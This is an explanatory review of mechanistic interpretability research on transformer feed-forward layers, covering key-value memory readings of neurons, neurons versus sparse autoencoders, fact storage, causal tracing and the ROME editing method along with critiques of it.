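The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where one neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 up, and one neuron in the last layer responded to sentences about television shows.

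Some of the patterns are loose. Most of the top prefixes for one neuron in layer 5 end in "press", but some describe a player pressing a button and others describe somebody talking to the press. A few prefixes, such as "Leto switched", fit neither of the two patterns the student wrote down.

As a further check, the researchers deleted the first, the last or a random token from the top prefixes of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token changed the neurons' activity most, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers, as would be expected if neurons there depend less on the exact final word.

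### What the values predict

Geva and colleagues projected each value through the unembedding and compared its top token with the word that actually followed the neuron's best-matching prefix. In layers 1 to 10 the two were almost never the same. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose, reaching 3.5%, compared with an expected 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000.

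The random token is a weak baseline. "The" makes up around one word in twenty of English text, so a value that always ranked "the" first might do about as well as the real ones. Many of the real values were more specific, however. Of the 100 values with the most confident top token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted token followed at least one of the neuron's 50 best prefixes. One value predicted "part", and 92% of its prefixes continued that way, as in "owing in large part". Another predicted "jail" and was right for 4% of its prefixes. Even in the best layer, more than 96% of neurons failed the original test. One possible reason is that lower layers represent words in different coordinates, which the unembedding would not decode correctly.

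Agreement with a single next word is also a narrow test. In 2022, Geva, Caciularu, Wang and Goldberg published a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, which looks at the whole set of tokens that a value favours. Those tokens often share a concept even when the top one isn't the next word. If a neuron has activity $a_i$, its value changes the odds of token $w$ against token $w'$ by a factor of

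$$\exp\big(a_i\,(u_w - u_{w'})\cdot v_i\big)$$

where $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding for $w$, and normalisation is left aside. With an activity of 2 and a projection that is higher by 1 for $w$ than for $w'$, the odds go up about sevenfold. One neuron can do this for a whole group of related words at once without singling out any of them.

The model's predictions came from many values together. On 4,000 prefixes from held-out text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were typically active. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its values. When a value's top token did match the layer's, the token was often a common word such as "of", or the prefix was only a few tokens long. Predictions were also combined across layers. Most of the time, adding the feed-forward output left the residual stream's top token unchanged. When the top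 token did change, it rarely became the feed-forward layer's top token and was usually a third token. Geva and colleagues guessed that the layer sometimes works as a veto, lowering the leading candidate's score so that another token replaces it.

### Testing the memory reading

Geva and colleagues edited inputs but never switched off a neuron, so they did not show that any prediction depends on the memory that seems to contain it. For each neuron, the students also saw only the 25 inputs that activated it most strongly. If a tenth of the neurons are active on a typical input, an average neuron is active on about ten million of the training tokens.

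The students also didn't label any neurons from an untrained model for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a routine analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The 25 prefixes that best match a random direction in the residual stream would probably also have something in common, because similar texts have similar vectors. The link between keys and next words is harder to explain this way, since there is no reason to expect an untrained value to favour the words that follow the prefixes its key matches best.

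In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) tested whether it matters which value is paired with which key. They trained models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters and compared the learned pairing with 999 random re-pairings of the same keys and values. On a measure of how symmetric the layer's update is, every trained model scored above all of its re-pairings. When they shuffled the values partway through training, each value changed to fit its new key, while the key stayed the same. The model therefore learns the pairs, as the key-value memory interpretation requires.

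What the pairs do fits that reading less well. In the 405-million-parameter model, 83% of the values pointed against the direction their own neuron responds to, compared with half before training. Adding such a value weakens the signal that set the neuron off. If $k \cdot x = 3$, the activity is about 3, and $k \cdot v = -0.2$, then afterwards

$$k \cdot (x + 3v) = 3 - 0.6 = 2.4$$

Most neurons affected the output through later layers, which read the changed residual stream. Few noticeably changed the logits directly, and most of those were near the end of the model. A list of top tokens describes these few neurons well but may describe the rest poorly.

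### Polysemantic neurons and the move to sparse autoencoders

The "press" neuron is a mild example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several things with no obvious connection. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one explanation for it. A model can have polysemantic neurons even when it doesn't have more features than neurons. For example, two neurons can represent two features along the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. These directions are orthogonal, so the features don't interfere, but each feature changes the activation of both neurons.

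The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two low interpretability figures from early work on language models, both from 2023. Anthropic's rating of a one-layer model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

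If features lie across neurons, reading the neurons one at a time will fail however carefully researchers do it. They turned to sparse autoencoders to find the directions instead:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $y$ might be the output of a feed-forward layer, $\hat{y}$ is its reconstruction, and $f$ contains the features' activations. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that it adds to the reconstruction, just as a neuron has a key and a value. There are usually more features than neurons.

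### Neurons and autoencoders compared

Although sparse autoencoders and feed-forward layers are much alike, surprisingly few researchers had checked whether the autoencoders' learned features beat the layers' own neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both on the same benchmark, using five models with up to nine billion parameters. The results below are for a middle layer. Explained variance is the share of the layer's output that the features reproduce, which is 100% by definition when the features are all of the layer's neurons. Probing accuracy measures how accurately the features can be used to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment.

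| Source of features | Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | Probing accuracy, Gemma 2 2B | Probing accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 70% | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder | 64% | 0.854 | – |
| All neurons | 100% | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 16% | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Untrained model | 100% | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The neurons score close to the autoencoder, but so does an untrained model. The benchmark also penalises a method for splitting a simple concept, such as "starts with S", across several features. On Gemma, the autoencoder's penalty was 0.087, where lower is better, while the untrained model's was 0.007 and the neurons' was zero. These results are as much a reason to doubt the benchmark as to prefer neurons. Ye and colleagues also inspected features by hand and found recognisable concepts about equally easily in the neurons and the autoencoder.

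Most transcoder features had no close counterpart among the neurons, and Ye and colleagues suspect that the transcoder learns features the layer doesn't have. But superposition would produce the same mismatch, because a feature spread over many neurons would not closely resemble any one of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two by intervening on the model. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The parents" should make "are" more likely than "is". They ranked neurons by estimated effect on the gap between the two logits and kept the highest. Every other neuron got its average activity, while attention went on running as usual. They scored the result as

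$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{kept}} - \text{gap}_{\text{none}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{intact}} - \text{gap}_{\text{none}}}$$

where "none" means that all neurons are at their averages. A score of 1 means the kept neurons do the whole job. The reverse test averages out the chosen neurons instead and should bring the same score down to about 0. Roughly 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, out of about 459,000 in the model, and circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller.

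Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they treated the coordinates of the layer's output as its neurons, though nothing in the architecture makes a single output coordinate meaningful. Hidden units are a better choice because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which may encourage features to align with them. Switching to hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference between neurons and autoencoders.

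Two hundred neurons explain a narrow behavior, the preference for a singular or plural verb in four sentence templates. The analysis doesn't detect neurons that matter equally in both versions of a sentence. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state as a step toward naming the state's capital. They could change the model's answer by steering these neurons.

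### The dispute of late 2026

Cammarata's essay makes a much broader claim. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. In a gated layer, this activity is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the layer sometimes adds the neuron's value and sometimes subtracts it. The two poles can therefore have different jobs. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures grow out of a single use. For example, one neuron learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and how many weak activations are included.

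Cammarata and four colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire followed with measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. The selection changes with every token, and a neuron zeroed for one word may be among the strongest for the next, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are idle. Average loss is also insensitive to the loss of rare facts, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on them. A model could lose many such facts and the average would barely change.

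The same team had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a random passage usually has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the team used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulation repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could have.

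The sceptics' most concrete reply was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token when the permitted rise in loss is fixed at Goodfire's 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

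Goodfire's own figure also looks less striking when the model's shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

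This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 neurons, because keeping every prediction in ordinary text nearly intact takes far more neurons than accounting for one choice between "is" and "are". But with so many neurons involved, nobody could read everything a large model does on a single token, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

In another LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and would like to see the results repeated on gibberish, on patterns that a model must pick up from the prompt, and on attempts to get around its safety training. The post reports no experiments, but the request is reasonable because neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text could behave differently on the inputs that worry safety researchers. There is also evidence against neurons from vision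 research. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in the image model AlexNet, principal components of the activity give more complete and more interpretable explanations than single neurons do. It is unclear how much this carries over to transformers.

### Facts spread over readable neurons

Later in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic turned to facts in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looking at what each neuron writes as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name, but its output is easy to interpret.

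In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts together about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers conclude that facts are distributed across many neurons but still readable.

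This differs considerably from a table with one fact per row. The "John" neuron plays the same role for a piece of software as for the authorship of a Gospel, so it doesn't contain the Gospel fact. It supplies a part that several facts use, and each fact seems to lie in a combination of parts. Someone who wanted to delete the Gospel fact could not simply delete the neuron. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

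Superposition could also occur in one part of the model but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where all layers share the same few thousand dimensions, but argues that having it in the neurons as well would create too much interference. Models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but shared parts like "John" could explain this without superposition in the neurons, because a modest number of neurons allows a very large number of combinations.

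### Writing facts into a layer by formula

Another way to study storage is to build a layer that stores facts and see what it costs. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, did this without any training. A fact in their setting is a key vector $k_i$, say for France, with a value vector $v_i$, say for Paris. These are the input and output of a whole fact, not the weights of one neuron. The layer is a gated one without its usual nonlinear function:

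$$\phi(x) = (A x) \odot (G x), \qquad m(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad B = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}$$

The entries of $A$ and $G$ are random numbers. All $F$ facts go into $B$, as a sum with one term per fact. For an input $z$ the layer returns

$$m(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i\,\big(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(z)\big), \qquad \phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(z) \;\propto\; (k_i \cdot z)^2 \ \text{approximately}$$

The layer returns each value in proportion to the squared overlap between its key and the input. Squaring helps because an exact match gets a weight of 1, while an overlap of 0.3 gets only 0.09. The layer stores a fact if the fact's key produces an output that points more towards the right value than towards any other.

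Small overlaps with all the other facts still add up to noise. For embeddings spread evenly in all directions, with $n$ neurons and vectors of $d$ entries, the right value beats the best wrong one by at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{n d}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Keeping this positive takes a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$. No design can improve on that rate if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. There are $F^F$ ways to assign $F$ values to $F$ keys, and picking out one of them takes $F \log F$ bits. Embeddings that bunch together, as they do in real models, raise the cost.

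Giving every fact its own neuron would take far more parameters. A gated neuron has $3d$ parameters, so the total would grow with $F \times d$. For a million facts, $\log F$ is about 14, while $d$ is usually in the thousands. In the efficient layer, every neuron takes part in every fact, so the layer is a key-value memory whose individual neurons mean nothing. Since $A$ and $G$ are random, the graduate students who looked for patterns in keys in 2020 would have found only what random directions offer.

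Garcia and colleagues also showed that a transformer can use such a layer. Because attention delivers a noisy version of the key, the right value has to outscore the others by a margin. They froze a layer that met this requirement and trained a one-layer transformer around it, and the transformer learned to look up facts.

All this shows that a feed-forward layer can store facts at the best possible rate. It doesn't show that trained models store them this way. The paper contains a theorem that seems to close the gap, since it says that any feed-forward layer is already a memory of this kind. Take any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_F$, let $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$ be the layer's outputs, and let $\hat{\Sigma}$ be the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$, assuming it has an inverse. Then

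$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}\,\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\phi(z) \;=\; B\,\hat{\Sigma}\,\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\phi(z) \;=\; m(z)$$

This derivation holds for any inputs, so even a random layer given gibberish would be an exact "memory" of that gibberish. The theorem, like the key-value formula, is a way of writing the layer down.

A matching rate doesn't prove that two layers use the same mechanism either, because different mechanisms can have the same capacity. Layers trained by gradient descent stored the same facts using between a sixth and a tenth of the parameters the best formula-built version needed, so training produces a more compact solution than the formula does. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis covers constructed layers in a one-layer transformer and leaves pretrained models for later.

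### A last layer that corrects predictions

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined the last of the twelve layers in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, and concluded that it does not retrieve facts. Only a normalisation and the unembedding come after this layer, so projection onto the vocabulary misses no effects through later layers.

Balogh attributed a specific role to 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, then tested whether the rest hold facts. On 160 prompts with a factual answer, he added up their contributions, starting with the largest. The right answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for the capital of France. The successes were phrases with hardly any other possible ending, such as "300,000 km per", which is completed by "second".

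A second test, on 20 prompts, removed the 20 neurons with the highest attribution scores for each answer. Earlier work had called such neurons "knowledge neurons". Removing them raised the answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average, but it should have fallen if they stored the answer. Much the same neurons had the highest scores for nearly every prompt, and they push the prediction towards words like "the". Ablating attention heads did lower the answer's probability, by 1.4 percentage points.

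On ordinary text the layer seems to correct predictions. Balogh counted how many of seven specific neurons were active to gauge how settled the prediction already was. The layer raised the probability of the actual next token by 0.187 when none of them were active and lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were. This is close to the veto that Geva and colleagues had guessed at.

The result covers only the last layer of one small model, which is probably the worst layer to search for retrieval. Balogh found no comparable structure in the other eleven layers. He accepts earlier evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers, and argues that the last layer serves a different function because it receives a nearly finished prediction. A fair test of retrieval would therefore have to intervene in the middle layers, using a prompt the model can answer correctly.

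## Locating and editing one fact in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues ran a test of this kind four years before Balogh, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They traced where the model handles a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, then changed the fact by rewriting one matrix in one feed-forward layer. The edit worked, but researchers still disagree about whether its success shows where the model had stored the fact.

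### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues named their method, is a form of denoising. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and predicts " Seattle". The researchers save every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and leave the other tokens alone. The noise has three times the spread of ordinary embeddings, and the model usually loses the answer.
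3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put one saved vector back, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest from there.

The effect of the restored vector is the probability of " Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, so full recovery would add about 18.5 percentage points. The table gives the average gains, with layers counted from 0.

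| What the researchers restored | Token | Layer of the peak | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole residual-stream vector | last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten feed-forward outputs | last of the subject | centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the prompt | centred on 32 | about 8.0 |

An effect in the late layers at the end of the prompt is expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the last subject token was new, and restoring a single vector there recovered nearly half of what the noise had removed.

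Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention layers separately to compare their effects. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered about four times as much as the attention outputs.

In another experiment, they restored one whole vector at the last subject token, rather than ten outputs at once, while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. The early vectors seem to help only if the feed-forward layers above can process them.

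From this, the team proposed that the middle feed-forward layers detect the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The averages hide exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric.

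### Rank-one model editing

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues tried to write a false fact into one middle layer. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the layer's second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, as a linear memory. The key is the activity of all the layer's neurons, $k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, and the value is the layer's whole output, $v = W_{\text{out}}k$, whereas Geva and colleagues give each neuron its own key and value.

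Suppose the columns of $K$ are the keys that the layer meets in ordinary text and the columns of $V$ are the matching values. ROME assumes that training has made $W = W_{\text{out}}$ the best fit to $WK \approx V$. The task is to find a new matrix that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for a chosen key $k_*$ and fits the old pairs as well as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and it has an exact solution:

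$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, which is what "rank-one" means. Its effect on any key $k$ is easy to work out:

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

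For the edited key, $\alpha = 1$ and the output is exactly $v_*$. For every other key, the layer adds the same change scaled by $\alpha$, so a good edit needs a large $\alpha$ for other wordings of the fact and a small one for everything else. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, measured $\alpha$ after ROME edits to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. On average, $\alpha$ was about 0.61 for paraphrases and 0.03 for prompts about other subjects. For questions that gave the object and asked for the subject, $\alpha$ averaged only 0.08.

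To compute the key, Meng and colleagues ran the model on the subject's name after 50 random openings and averaged the neurons' activity at the last subject token. They then used gradient descent to find the value, a vector that makes the model give the new answer when used as the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was before. The search doesn't change any weights, but the vector it finds depends on every later layer.

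"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduces CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability, and uses 7,500 of them to evaluate edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns below give the percentage of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The third gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer, still correct there, remained more probable.

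| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

On zsRE, an older test, accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2% both before and after the edit. This is weak evidence of precision, since the other methods hardly changed it either. Facts about similar subjects are a harder test, and ROME did well on them. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

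When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at other tokens and layers, edits worked best at the last subject token, and those around layer 18 generalized best to paraphrases. Tracing had identified the same region, so they concluded that they knew both where and how the model stores facts. But the two results that agreed were averages over many facts.

### Does the trace predict where an edit will work?

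If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters, completes correctly. For each layer, they restored a window of five feed-forward outputs and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back. Then they ran ROME on the same fact at nine different layers and scored every edit:

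$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between trace and score was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the trace raised that to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest trace at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor edit, yet the editing methods could still change them.

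Some of these figures are less damaging than they look, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within most layers for a trace to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also varied the model, dataset, success measure and editing goal, which included erasing and strengthening facts, and they used fine-tuning as well as ROME. Across these settings, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more to predict, yet the trace never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise on the subject.

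Their explanation is that tracing shows where information about the fact is present while the model runs, whereas an edit only has to add a vector strong enough to override that information, which it can do from many layers. They still accept the average tracing result for the last subject token, and note that ROME works better there than at other tokens.

Unreliable traces could also produce a correlation near zero. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the Eiffel Tower and " Paris" picked layer 16 for the prompt "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". If the wording can shift the result by eight layers, tracing may still be right on average, but a trace can't reliably choose the layer for a particular fact.

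The average result has held up in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two diffusion models and two ordinary ones of similar size. In all four, the lower and middle feed-forward layers stood out at the last subject token. Edits to both diffusion models also worked best at that token. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those that stood out in tracing, and Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

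Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question the inference in the other direction, from a successful edit to a location. They searched for the best possible edit at each place they tested. In one example, edits at random places worked as well as retraining the whole model, so success at the suspected place was weak evidence of where the behaviour came from. The same objection applies to ROME, because it uses gradient descent to choose a vector for its effect on the output.

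Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, suggest why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing doesn't locate it. Patching a few directions in a vector can activate a path to the output that the model doesn't normally use, and they link this effect to rank-one edits like ROME's.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer the best defence of localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, but they abandon causal tracing. They agree that it is a poor guide, since edits confined to the components it identified often did no better than edits to the whole model. They think tracing the output favours components that fetch and format an answer, and that editing those components leaves the underlying fact intact. For facts about athletes, they instead looked for the feed-forward layers where a probe on the activations at the athlete's name quickly became able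 to identify the athlete's sport.

They fine-tuned only those layers in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the edits changed the sport of selected athletes, the old answer was harder to recover with multiple-choice questions, and retraining on half of the edited facts brought back less of the other half. Editing random sets of feed-forward layers gave weaker results on these tests. This is better evidence for a location than a changed answer alone, because an edit that merely overrides the fact should be easy to bypass. However, it is evidence for a group of layers, not for a single matrix.

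### Knowledge neurons for facts and grammar

The "knowledge neurons" in the scores above come from a narrower claim. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that two to five feed-forward neurons are enough to express a fact. They scored each neuron by how the answer's probability changes as its activity rises from zero to its normal value $\bar{a}$:

$$\text{score} = \bar{a}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma\bar{a})}{\partial a}\,d\gamma = P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$$

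The second equality follows from basic calculus and means that a neuron's score is the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. Zeroing the chosen neurons and seeing the probability fall therefore largely repeats the selection step.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. Their main example uses BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, and looks at the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. One neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another appeared for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that".

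Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely. This held for words outside the search, such as "several" and "both", so the circularity can't explain it. But the probability of "scattered" also fell, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The neuron seems to track which words usually go with plural nouns, which only roughly matches the grammatical rule.

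Zeroing the neurons also had little effect on the model's final choice between a correct and an incorrect form, reversing at most 5.2% of its decisions. For facts, such edits succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time in an earlier evaluation. Niu and colleagues found that neurons for grammar and for facts were about equally concentrated and lay in the same upper layers, which goes against the older view that models handle grammar in lower layers than meaning. The comparison covers only neurons that this search can find, so it is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism.

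Niu and colleagues also tested ROME. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with tooth pain to a dentist. Changing the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is" changed the verb for "authors" but not for "pilots". They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which do not qualify as knowledge.

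The toothache example is the more serious problem for ROME, because a model that had learned the new fact should apply it to a synonym. The failure with Rome is weaker evidence, because Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME edits work in one direction, and models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about B. A feed-forward layer could still store a one-way link, though such a link may be a poor sort of knowledge.

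Niu and colleagues also repeated the causal traces on grammar and found no separation between an early feed-forward site and a late attention site. Many of the factual traces lacked this separation too.

### Restoring several layers at once

Most of the evidence for a feed-forward site comes from windows of layers, because single layers had too little effect to measure. A window can make a weak peak look strong. Suppose a model has only two candidate answers, and the right one starts with a logit 3 below the other. Restoring any one of five layers raises the right answer's logit by 1 relative to the other. Restoring one layer lifts the probability of the right answer from 4.7% to 11.9%, a gain of 7.2 points. Restoring all five at once lifts it to 88.1%, a gain of 83 points, while five separate gains of 7.2 would total only 36. The layers don't interact in this example, so the extra gain comes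 only from measuring probability instead of logits.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the effect of restoring a window of layers together in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. With Meng and colleagues' noise and probability measure, the peak for windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the sums. With other measures, the peak for windows was still usually at least 20% higher, so the probability measure can't fully explain the difference. Restoring several layers together may also keep corrupted information from flowing between them, or the layers may do something together that none does alone.

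The choice of corruption mattered even more. Instead of adding noise, Zhang and Nanda replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, which keeps the prompt ordinary. The feed-forward peak hardly stood out with this method, while the peak with noise was two to five times as high. The importance of the last subject token also depended on the measure. In the swapped prompts, its total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. Noise may push the model into states that never occur in normal use, so a result that depends so much on it needs support from other tests.

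Newer studies have had the same difficulty with single layers. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Khwaja, Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two-choice questions, such as whether ergotamine or araldite is a vasoconstrictor agent. They changed the drug group in the question so that the other option became correct, then restored the model's internal values from the original question. Restoring a single feed-forward layer had minimal effect, so they restored about ten together.

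Patching windows in layers 0–10 had the strongest effects, mostly at tokens in the middle of the group's name and much less at its last token. The study says this differs from Meng and colleagues' findings, but the experiment's design could explain the result. If the name changes from "vasoconstrictor agents" to "bronchoconstrictor agents", the last word is the same in both prompts, so a patch there has less to restore.

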